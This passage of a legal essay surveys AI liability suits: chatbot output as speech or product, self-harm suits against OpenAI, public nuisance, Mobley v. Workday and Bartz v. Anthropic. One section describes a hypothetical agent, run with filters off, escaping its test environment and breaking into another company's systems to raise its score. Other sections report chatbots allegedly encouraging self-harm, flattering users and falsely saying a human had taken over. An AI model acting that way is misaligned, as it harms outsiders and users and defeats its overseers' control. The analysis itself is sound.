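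Starbuck based some of his other allegations on the chatbot's own output, which allegedly included claims that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him and that its bias against him was deliberate. Google reasonably objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant lying, and a federal judge might well have found these allegations implausible. But Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could conceivably win, and Judge Meghan Adams called the theory "sensational" without rejecting it, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

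### Have other judges followed Garcia?

So far *Garcia* seems to have influenced plaintiffs' complaints more than other judges' rulings. Its distinction between design and ideas came from the social media addiction cases, in which judges examined each feature separately. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats *Garcia* as extending that approach to chatbots. The approach has since held up at trial. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first social media addiction case to reach a jury, jurors awarded damages against Meta and Google. Hilbert describes *Garcia* as treating an entire chatbot as a product, but that overlooks Conway's exception for ideas and expressions.

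The clearest contrary ruling is *Angelilli v. Activision*, decided shortly before *Garcia*. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive, reasoning that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". Conway didn't discuss that case. But people designed the games on Roblox, so a judge could accept *Angelilli* and still doubt that a chatbot's replies are anyone's expression.

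Several pending cases raise the question of whether chatbot output is speech or a product. A father has sued Google over the suicide of his son, who used its chatbot Gemini. Google moved to dismiss in May 2026, arguing that product law doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The plaintiffs answered that the outputs "are not speech at all", as MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). No ruling on either motion appeared to have been published by early December.

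Some early victories for plaintiffs have little to do with how courts classify chatbot output. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal wrongful-death suit against OpenAI continue, but decided only that it didn't have to wait for a similar case in state court, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Legislators could settle whether software is a product. The European Union's new product-liability rules, which cover products sold from December 9, 2026, expressly include software. The AI LEAD Act could do something similar in the United States, but Congress can't remove First Amendment protection by statute.

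### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

The parents of Zane Shamblin, a young man who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that it stayed engaged with suicidal users when it should have ended the conversation, romanticized their son's thoughts, and displayed a false message that a human was taking over (McGuireWoods, 2025). Other families object to what they call its "sycophantic design", meaning a tendency to agree with the user.

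A court could apply Conway's distinction by asking whether the company could fix the flaw without the court deciding which ideas the chatbot may express. Courts ask a similar question when they separate design from content under Section 230.

| Alleged flaw | Could the company fix it without restricting ideas? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Design |
| A false message that a human is taking over | Yes | Design, or a false statement about the service |
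| Training that rewards agreement with the user | Mostly | Disputed |
| One reply that romanticizes suicide | No | Content |

Goldman thinks the distinction is nonsensical. He argues that an app's design is itself expression, that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing the content, and that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened the last argument a month after *Garcia*, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. His second argument is stronger, particularly for sycophancy. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users looks like design because it appears on every topic, but a jury would learn about it by reading what the chatbot wrote.

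The design claims may also be more useful in broad suits because every user gets the same app without an age check, while each conversation is different.

### A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice

Marsh's product claim is harder to make than Garcia's because the flaw is in the information itself. She read a false statement about a medicine, just as the mushroom hunters in *Winter* read false statements about mushrooms. Parley Inc. would argue that her case is the same as theirs, with a chatbot in place of a book.

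Marsh's best answer is that the chatbot is more like the aeronautical chart than the encyclopedia. A reader of an encyclopedia has to apply general information to the mushroom in front of her, whereas Marsh described her own prescription and got an instruction about it, with no way to check how the software had reached it. She would also sue over the missing pharmacist filter, which is a design choice. These are good arguments, but a judge in the Ninth Circuit could reject them without misreading *Winter*.

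A notice that "Parley can make mistakes" would help the company less than OpenAI's warnings did in *Walters*, because Riehl didn't believe the output he read, while Marsh acted on hers. She also wouldn't learn from a general notice that the chatbot had answered 9% of questions about blood thinners unsafely, so her failure-to-warn claim might survive even if her design claim did not.

American courts avoid judging whether religious advice is sound, which is a further problem for the pastor who blames his embolism on ChatGPT's spiritually phrased advice. His lawyers would do better to rely on specific false statements ChatGPT made about his symptoms.

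### An agent that breaks into a computer system

Hilbert describes a cybersecurity agent that its developers ran with its safety filters switched off to measure what it could do. The agent escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems. The intrusion lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 recorded actions, all aimed at getting a higher test score.

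A free-speech defense would be very weak here. Computer code can be expressive when someone publishes it for others to read, but commands that open another company's server don't communicate an idea to anyone. If the agent had sent an employee a false message to get a password, the First Amendment would not have protected that message either, because it does not protect fraud.

The hacked company might still lose a product claim. Strict liability generally covers injured people and damaged property, not purely financial losses, and courts have not settled whether copied or corrupted data counts as property. Strict liability also generally applies only to products that a company has sold or otherwise put on the market, so even a dangerous model may not qualify while it is still in internal testing.

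Hacking law has a different gap. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit indicated that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute, and Techdirt observed that the challenge is working out which person. The statute also requires intent, which is hard to show if the engineers only told the agent to score well on a test. The hacked company would probably have a better negligence claim, because the engineers switched off the filters without making sure the agent couldn't get out.

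## Public nuisance: suing over harm to the whole community

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Negligence and product liability, by contrast, start with an injured person or company. In twelfth-century England, public nuisance was the king's remedy against people who blocked roads and rivers, as the Supreme Court of Oklahoma recounted in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). Oklahoma's judges have applied it to a leaking oil pipeline, an overgrown hedge and a house with forty cats.

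Public nuisance law is attractive for broad suits because a government can sue without identifying individual victims and because the usual remedy is abatement, which means stopping the nuisance or paying to clean it up.

A government may also avoid the statistical problem that defeats individual plaintiffs. If a state has 2 million users of the chatbot that raises the yearly rate of an illness from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 people, 300 of them will fall ill each year, 100 because of the chatbot. The state doesn't need to know which 100 to calculate its loss. If its public health program spends $50,000 on each patient, the chatbot costs it $5 million a year.

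### Shared rights, special injuries and control

The state would still have to show that the illness interferes with a public right. The Oklahoma court defined this as a right to something indivisible, like air, water or a public road, and held that many private injuries together don't violate such a right. It relied on a 2004 case in which Chicago accused gun makers of oversupplying the market. In that case, the Illinois Supreme Court warned that recognizing a public right to be free from other people's criminal misuse of a lawful product could make brewers liable for harm caused by drunk drivers.

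By this test, the injuries from Parley's bad medical answers are probably private, however many there are, since each user takes pills based on the answer she received. An AI agent that shut down a city's water supply would interfere with a public right, so the doctrine best fits the rarest and largest AI harms.

Under the special-injury rule, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured her in a different way from everyone else. If a company digs a trench across a road, a cyclist who falls in and breaks her leg can sue, but a commuter who is only delayed cannot, whether she loses ten minutes a day or an hour. Ellen Marsh's stroke would probably count as a special injury, but Tamlyn Hunt, who included public nuisance among his claims against OpenAI, described no comparable injury. He might not have needed one in state court, because the Hawaii Supreme Court relaxed the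 rule in 1982 in a dispute over access to a beach.

Many courts also require the defendant to have controlled the source of the harm when the harm occurred. The Oklahoma judges thought Johnson & Johnson had lost control of its opioids once it sold them to wholesalers. Most chatbot companies would struggle to argue that they lacked control. Parley Inc., for example, runs its chatbot on its own servers and could change the answers overnight. A developer that lets anyone download its model is more like Johnson & Johnson, because it can't recall the copies.

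California, home to several of the largest AI developers, is less strict about control. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld nuisance liability against three companies that had, decades earlier, promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

### Climate: two decades of suits and no damages

In July 2004, eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five electric power companies, which they called the country's largest emitters of carbon dioxide. They asked a federal judge to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. The companies produced a quarter of the American power industry's emissions but only 2.5% of the world's total.

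The trial judge dismissed the case under the political-question doctrine, which keeps federal judges out of disputes that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or that no legal standard can settle. An appeals court revived it. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court split four to four on whether the plaintiffs could bring the case, which left in place the appeals court's ruling that they could. The Court then rejected their main claim on a different ground, displacement.

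The claim rested on federal common law, the rules that federal judges make where Congress has left a gap. The Court held that Congress had filled this gap by giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate carbon dioxide. That would be true even if the agency decided not to regulate.

The Alaskan village of Kivalina, which has about 400 residents and was losing land to storms as the sea ice shrank, sued about two dozen energy companies for money instead of a cap on emissions. It sought the cost of moving, which it put at up to $400 million. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that displacement applied to claims for damages too, so the village received no money.

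*Juliana v. United States* was a constitutional case, not a nuisance case, but the judges had a similar worry. Twenty-one young people asked for a court-ordered national plan to cut emissions, rather than damages. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that government policy had helped cause real injuries to some of them. It still ordered the case dismissed, by two votes to one, because it thought no judge had the power to order, design or supervise such a plan.

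In 2011, the Supreme Court left open claims under state law, and local governments have been using them since. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in state court in 2018, seeking help paying for damage from climate change. Legal Planet, a law blog, lists heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods among the causes of Boulder's rising costs. The parties spent five years arguing over which court should hear the case. The trial judge then let many of the claims proceed, agreeing with Boulder that it was not trying to limit fossil fuel production, according to The Denver Gazette (2025).

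Boulder's choice of remedy helped it here, because a judge who awards money for flood repairs doesn't have to decide how much oil a country should burn. The companies reply that enough damages awards would change how much oil they sell anyway. President Trump's administration warned that "every locality in the country could sue essentially anyone in the world" (Fortune, 2026).

The US Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder* on October 5, 2026, and must decide whether federal law blocks such claims and whether it has the power to hear the case yet. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) describes a majority that seemed doubtful about Boulder's case, while Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reports that the justices also seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits. Only eight justices took part, according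 to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026), and a tie would leave Boulder's win in Colorado's highest court standing. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027.

The federal government has also complicated the companies' argument. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, points out that in February 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Boulder can now ask why a federal statute should block its suit if the agency in charge no longer accepts the finding behind its climate rules. The companies can cite the 2011 ruling that an agency's inaction makes no difference, but that ruling concerned judge-made federal law, which Congress can displace much more easily than it can override state law.

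The answer could affect more than two dozen pending climate suits. None had reached trial by September 2026, nine years after the first was filed, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026).

### Tobacco: the states won without winning on nuisance

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954 and collected almost nothing for four decades. The companies argued that smokers knew the risks and chose to take them, and juries tended to agree.

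In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Because the plaintiff was the state rather than a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and many included a public nuisance claim among several others. The nuisance claims did badly when judges examined them. In 1997 a federal judge dismissed Texas's nuisance claim but let other parts of the case continue.

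By then the tobacco companies' internal documents had become a bigger problem for them. A paralegal had leaked thousands of pages showing what one company knew about nicotine, and Minnesota was getting millions more through discovery. Four states, including Texas, settled separately for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 settled for about $206 billion over 25 years, and the companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters. They quickly raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by about 45 cents, so smokers paid for much of the settlement.

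### Opioids: a lost appeal and a national settlement

Public nuisance was much more important in the opioid litigation. It was central to some 3,000 suits by state and local governments, Miller (2021) reported in *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson*. Trial judges let most of the claims proceed, according to *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, a commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute.

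Oklahoma's opioid case was the first to go to trial. After 33 days of trial without a jury, a judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors about the drugs' safety. Its marketing claimed, for example, that patients who kept asking for higher doses were undertreated rather than addicted, and needed more of the drug. The judge ordered the company to pay $465 million, enough to fund one year of treatment and prevention programs. The state had asked for twenty years of funding, or about $9.3 billion.

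In November 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma reversed the judgment against Johnson & Johnson by five votes to one. The majority found that the case involved no public right and that the company did not control the opioids after selling them. It also objected that nuisance claims have no time limit, so a company could be held liable for a product decades after selling it. The majority noted that Johnson & Johnson had sold only 3% of the state's prescription opioids but had been ordered to pay for harm from all of them.

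Justice James Edmondson dissented, but he also disagreed with the trial judge. He thought misleading doctors could be a public nuisance, but he would have made the company pay only for the harm it had caused. This is a better response to the 3% problem, which justifies reducing the award but not abolishing the claim. Three percent of $465 million is about $14 million. The right award might be higher, because advice to prescribe more opioids may also have increased other companies' sales.

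The state had settled with Purdue for $270 million and with Teva for $85 million before trial, for a total of $355 million. The appeal overturned the award it had won at trial against the remaining company.

The national pattern is similar. Four months before the Oklahoma ruling, Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle with governments across the country. Settlements with manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies have since passed $50 billion. But appeals courts have continued to resist nuisance claims. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product-liability statute bars claims of this kind, which undid a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

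Companies pay to settle weak claims for huge sums because even a small chance of losing is expensive. If a company has a 10% chance of losing $9.3 billion, its expected loss is $930 million, before legal fees. Plaintiffs have this leverage only if they get past the motion to dismiss, which the opioid plaintiffs mostly did and the climate plaintiffs in federal court did not.

### Should a judge weigh an industry's costs and benefits?

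The judges who rejected these suits repeatedly reasoned that someone has to balance an industry's harms against its benefits, and that a court is the wrong place to do it. In the power companies' case, the Supreme Court explained that a judge can't commission studies, assemble a panel of experts or invite public comment, and sees only the evidence the parties bring. One trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind another, so two power plants could end up with different limits for no good reason. The Oklahoma court added that opioids relieve pain for many people, and that elected officials should decide how to deal with addiction.

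The reply is that judges can restrain dangerous activities when they have to, and did so long before legislatures wrote statutes about them. The Supreme Court ordered New York City to stop dumping garbage off the New Jersey coast. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper*, where fumes from two smelters were killing forests across the state line, the Court limited how many tons of sulfur one of them could release per day, with a lower limit in the growing season, and appointed a chemistry professor to inspect the works.

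But those cases had one or two polluters and visible damage. When Missouri sued over Chicago's sewage, the Court agreed to hear the case but ruled against Missouri in 1906 because it had not proved that the sewage was causing typhoid downstream. A judge can set a limit for a smelter without deciding how much copper the country needs, but an order stopping every leading AI developer would also stop any medical research and other useful work their next models might have done. The judge would have to put some value on that work.

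The argument that courts should leave the matter to other branches of government is weaker for AI in one respect. The states that lost in 2011 could petition the EPA for rules and sue if it refused without a good reason. Congress does not appear to have given any agency comparable power over the training of frontier AI, so plaintiffs who lose in court can only ask legislators to act, and legislators have no duty to respond.

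### Which campaign does AI resemble?

It depends on the harm. A suit over injuries to chatbot users has little in common with one over a future catastrophe.

| | Climate | Tobacco | Opioids | Injuries to chatbot users | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past injury | Real, but hard to trace to one emitter | Decades of medical studies | Thousands of deaths in Oklahoma alone | Individual deaths and illnesses, little data on whole populations | None yet |
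| Companies responsible | Thousands | A handful | Dozens | Usually one per victim | A few leading developers, some abroad |
| Internal documents | Some | Millions of pages | Many | Few public so far | Mostly what developers choose to publish |
| Main plaintiffs | Cities, counties, states | States | States, cities, counties | Families, some states | Individuals, advocacy groups |
| Money | Apparently none | About $246 billion | More than $50 billion | Private settlements | None |

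The chatbot injuries resemble opioid injuries at an early stage. A state could make a fairly strong case if it sued one company over the state's own spending on, say, emergency psychiatric care, and could show that the company had told the public its chatbot was safe while the company's tests showed otherwise. The state would also need population data that hardly anyone has collected, and a court that doesn't treat each user's breakdown as a separate private injury. That last requirement could defeat the case in Oklahoma, but perhaps not in California.

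Suits over catastrophe are more like the climate cases, but in some ways weaker. Kivalina had already lost land, while the catastrophe these suits allege has not happened. Private plaintiffs, such as the advocacy groups whose November 2026 suit includes a nuisance theory, also face the special-injury rule, which is hard to satisfy when the alleged danger is to everyone. In the plaintiffs' favor, there are far fewer frontier developers than emitters of carbon dioxide, and each developer controls what it trains.

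These plaintiffs also have an old example in their favor. The Oklahoma court quoted a standard summary of American law that lists storing explosives in the middle of a city as a public nuisance, and neighbors can sue before anything explodes. Judges will sometimes forbid a danger in advance, though they usually want proof that serious harm is highly probable. They have long experience of what happens when a warehouse of explosives catches fire, but no such record for a model that nobody has trained yet.

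## What the surviving suits have in common

The village of Kivalina and the city and county of Boulder both sued to make energy companies help pay for climate damage. Kivalina's suit failed without a trial, while Boulder's was still pending in late 2026. Comparing similar suits makes it easier to see which difference mattered.

| What the two suits share | Survived | Failed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
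| Money for climate damage | Boulder | Kivalina | Boulder relied on state law, Kivalina on federal common law |
| Bylines removed from news articles | The Intercept | Raw Story, until an appeals court revived its suit | The judge's view of the injury |
| Investment scam ads on Meta | *Bouck*, until June 2026 | *Suddeth* | In *Bouck*, Meta's AI had allegedly written the ads |
| Internet data used to train chatbots | The suit against Google, once it had shrunk to copyright | *A.T. v. OpenAI* | One claim instead of eleven |
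| Harm from how platforms work | The social media addiction cases | *Bogard v. TikTok* | The *Bogard* parents wanted the companies to remove more videos |
| One man's rejected job applications | Derek Mobley's second complaint against Workday | His first | The second explained Workday's role in hiring |

Six hand-picked pairs can suggest explanations but can't show how often each one holds. In the first two, the plaintiffs had suffered nearly the same harm, and the outcome depended on the source of law or on the judge. "Survived" means only that a judge let the suit continue. Only one plaintiff in the middle column, in the addiction cases, had won at trial.

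### The social media addiction cases

Families, school districts and states accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube's owner Google of making their apps addictive to young people. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reports more than 3,000 such suits in federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of Oakland manages them together. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles manages hundreds more brought under California law.

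The plaintiffs say that the companies chose features such as endless feeds and constant notifications to keep teenagers on the apps, and knew that some would be unable to stop using them. They also say that this compulsive use harmed the teenagers regardless of what they were looking at. This last claim gets the theory past Section 230. A girl kept awake by notifications at 2 a.m. loses sleep whatever they are about.

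Kuhl rejected the product-liability claims in 2023 because she did not think the apps were products, but she let a negligence claim continue. Before the first trial, she let the plaintiffs' experts testify if they focused on the apps' design rather than the companies' decisions to allow particular content, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025).

That trial, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed her social media addiction for depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body, plus $3 million in punitive damages, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

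Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside in June. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* (2026) quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". Meta expects an appeals court to overturn this. It can reasonably argue that the design does damage only in combination with content, since an endless feed of blank squares would addict nobody. But that doesn't make the design irrelevant, just as a slot machine's design matters even though the machine would addict nobody without prizes.

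News reports differed on what the Ninth Circuit decided in the federal cases on August 10, 2026, and The Next Web published both readings. *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reported that the court had put off the Section 230 question until after the trials, while *A US court just cleared thousands of social media harm lawsuits* (2026) described a ruling that "chips away" at the industry's legal shield.

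The opinion itself, the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), supports part of each reading. A company that loses a motion to dismiss can appeal at once only if the order:

1. settles a question conclusively;
2. settles one that is separate from the merits;
3. would escape effective review after the trial.

Meta argued that it met the third condition because Section 230, which says "no cause of action may be brought", gave it a right not to face these suits at all. The judges replied that these words only override conflicting state laws. They held that Section 230 is a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit. Meta's appeal therefore came too early, since an appeal after the trial can protect it well enough. The court did not decide whether Section 230 defeats any of the addiction claims.

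Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled for the companies on part of that question. As the Ninth Circuit recounts, she found that Section 230 put "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims of states and school districts, because many of the features they challenged were ways of publishing other people's posts. She was also skeptical of the failure-to-warn claims and let them continue only "for now".

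The states' trial against Meta began on August 18. They had sued in 2023 under a federal children's privacy law and state consumer-protection statutes, and Meta calculated that their demands came to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The parties settled for $17 billion eight days later, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. Meta will pay over ten years, so the annual cost is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The judge approved the deal the same day, Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reported.

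Meta also agreed to change its apps. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from minors and give an independent auditor broad access to information. In 2023, Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred the individual plaintiffs from suing over the lack of default time limits and nighttime blocks. The states obtained both by settling, because a company can agree to terms that a judge might have no power to order.

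Some of the terms depend on Meta's rivals. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta owes the last $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settle with the states, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026). These conditions are a clever answer to the objection that helped defeat Tamlyn Hunt, that restraining one company just sends its users to the others.

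### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

Anti-discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. In his first complaint, Mobley called the company an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough facts to support this, but she let him rewrite it. In his second complaint, he added that Workday was the employers' agent. On this theory, the employers had handed Workday the job of deciding which applicants to reject, which their own staff used to do. Lin accepted the theory, and Maynard Nexsen's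 *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an agent counts as an "employer" under the three federal statutes Mobley relied on.

To use the agency theory, Mobley had to allege that Workday's software takes part in the hiring decision, for example by recommending some applicants over others. The maker of a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer typed in is not the employer's agent.

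Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination. His remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice hurts one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. Suppose the software recommends 30% of applicants under 40 and 18% of older ones. Older applicants are then recommended at 60% of the younger group's rate, and that gap is itself evidence of a violation. Group statistics like these seldom prove an ordinary injury claim, but Mobley can start with them. Each applicant may later have to show that they would otherwise have had a chance at the job.

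Mobley then asked to represent other rejected applicants aged 40 or over. Workday called the proposed group "staggeringly broad", with millions of dissimilar workers and innumerable employers, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Lin gave the request preliminary approval in May 2025. Because this is a collective action, people must opt in, unlike in a class action (Holland & Knight, 2025). They had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

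The case also survived a change in government policy. The federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law had backed Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate-impact theories, as Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* recounts. Private plaintiffs don't need the agency's support, so Lin could still let the case expand three weeks later.

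### The self-harm suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, a few months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people who loved him when he told it about his mental health problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

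In its November answer, OpenAI disputed causation, saying that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both claims could matter a great deal to a jury, but they do little to help end the case early, because someone has to read the whole chat history and decide what difference the chatbot made. OpenAI gave the court transcripts under seal, and the family chose to keep only some portions secret, according to OpenAI (2025).

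In February 2026 a judge brought twelve suits together in San Francisco, although the Raines objected. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused the suits until a judge could take charge of them. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

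By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit alleges that the chatbot began acting as a philosophy mentor after the boy mentioned a book about the Stoic Marcus Aurelius, and that it later described Seneca's death in romantic terms and helped him schedule posts to appear after his suicide. OpenAI argues that product-liability law doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. Schulman did not appear to have ruled on this by early December.

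So these suits are more accurately called pending than surviving. The clearest early ruling for a family in such a case is still *Garcia*, which came from another court and concerned another company's chatbot. In April 2026, the judge in the federal suit *Lyons v. OpenAI* decided only that the case didn't have to wait for a similar one in state court. Some reports count that order as a second victory, and Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents the plaintiff, lists it as "Motion to Dismiss Denied".

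### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a library was not. He let copyright owners sue as a class over the downloads, and in September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

The settlement came to roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 works, before legal fees. No author could easily have proved a loss of that size. If each author lost one $30 sale per pirated copy, the total loss was about $14 million, and Anthropic paid about a hundred times that.

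The difference comes from statutory damages, which are sums that a law sets in advance for people who can't prove what they lost. For works registered in time, copyright law allows between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 works, the minimum is about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic might have owed more than it could pay after a trial, so it accepted a $1.5 billion settlement.

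Suppose Congress set similar damages of $1,000 for every unsafe medical answer. The chatbot Parley gives 90,000 of those a year about blood thinners, so Parley Inc. could owe $90 million without anyone proving that it caused a stroke. Even then, users who ignored the bad answer would probably lack standing in federal court, because *TransUnion* requires a concrete injury as well as a violation of the statute.

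### Five explanations

Lawyers might explain the surviving suits by pointing to an identified victim, harm that has already happened, narrow conduct, a statute that fits, or a demand for money instead of a court order. None of these features is necessary or sufficient for a suit to survive.

| Explanation | A suit that survived without it | A suit that failed despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified victim | The states' suit against Meta | *Twitter v. Taamneh* |
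| Completed harm | A woman's request for protection from a stalker | The Buffalo shooting suits |
| Narrow conduct | Boulder | *xAI v. OpenAI* |
| A statute that fits | *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Most of the class in *TransUnion* |
| Money as the main remedy | The states' suit against Meta | Kivalina |

Standing rules come close to requiring private plaintiffs in federal court to identify a specific victim. States are the main exception. But identifying a victim does not guarantee success. The family in *Taamneh* could name the dead man, the gunman and the nightclub, and they still lost.

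Plaintiffs can sometimes win court orders before any harm has occurred. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend, who had just left a mental health facility and would, she said, use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Like Hunt, she feared a future harm. But she could identify the person and the account and explain why the danger was immediate, and OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed almost no burden on it. Judges seem more wary of long chains of guesses than of future harm itself.

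Of the five traits, narrow conduct best fits the surviving suits, provided that "narrow" describes what the company did rather than how many people it affected. Mobley's group may include millions of people, but they all complain about one screening system. The states accused Meta of harming a generation, but they listed specific features and false statements. A rough test is whether a judge could complete the sentence "the company should have" with a specific act. The Habibs could complete it with "ended the conversation", but Hunt's version was "adopted comprehensive safety measures", which is too vague to identify a specific act.

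K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that plaintiffs' lawyers increasingly aim their complaints at an AI system's guardrails, default settings and marketing, so that the case looks like a dispute about a product. The claim that narrow suits survive may be partly circular, because almost any surviving suit can look narrow afterwards. Boulder's suit is hard to call narrow, though, since it concerns decades of fossil fuel sales. Narrowness also doesn't help if the complaint fails to identify what the defendant did wrong. xAI could identify the stolen files but not any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

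Mobley's case depended on a statute that fit the claim, and such a statute helped the plaintiffs greatly in *Bartz*. But K.G.M. won on ordinary negligence, which judges developed without a legislature. Statutes can also end a case. In *Bouck*, a securities law barred the investors' class action.

Of the features these suits share, the demand for money explains their survival the least. Kivalina asked only for money and lost, while the states got both money and redesigned apps from Meta. The remedy seems to matter mainly when a judge would have to supervise a whole industry or a national policy, as in *Juliana*. An order to hide like counts from teenagers is much easier to write and enforce.

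### Sympathy, state courts, lawyers and early evidence

Judges' sympathy for plaintiffs does not seem to explain which suits survive. *Raine* and *Garcia* each involve a child's death, but the families of the Buffalo victims lost, and few plaintiffs deserve more sympathy. Mobley's job rejections and the *Bartz* authors' pirated books are much less moving, and those suits went further. Sympathy probably has more influence on juries, and on companies that would rather settle than face one.

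Filing in state court is a better explanation, but only a partial one. Kuhl's court produced the first addiction verdict, and Boulder has won in Colorado's courts. But the Buffalo suits failed in state court, while *Mobley*, *Bartz*, *Garcia* and the states' case against Meta all survived in federal court. According to Hagens Berman, Judge Richard Seeborg wrote in *Lyons* that federal courts frequently hear negligence and product-liability questions about new technology. State court most benefits plaintiffs like Hunt, who would fail the federal standing test.

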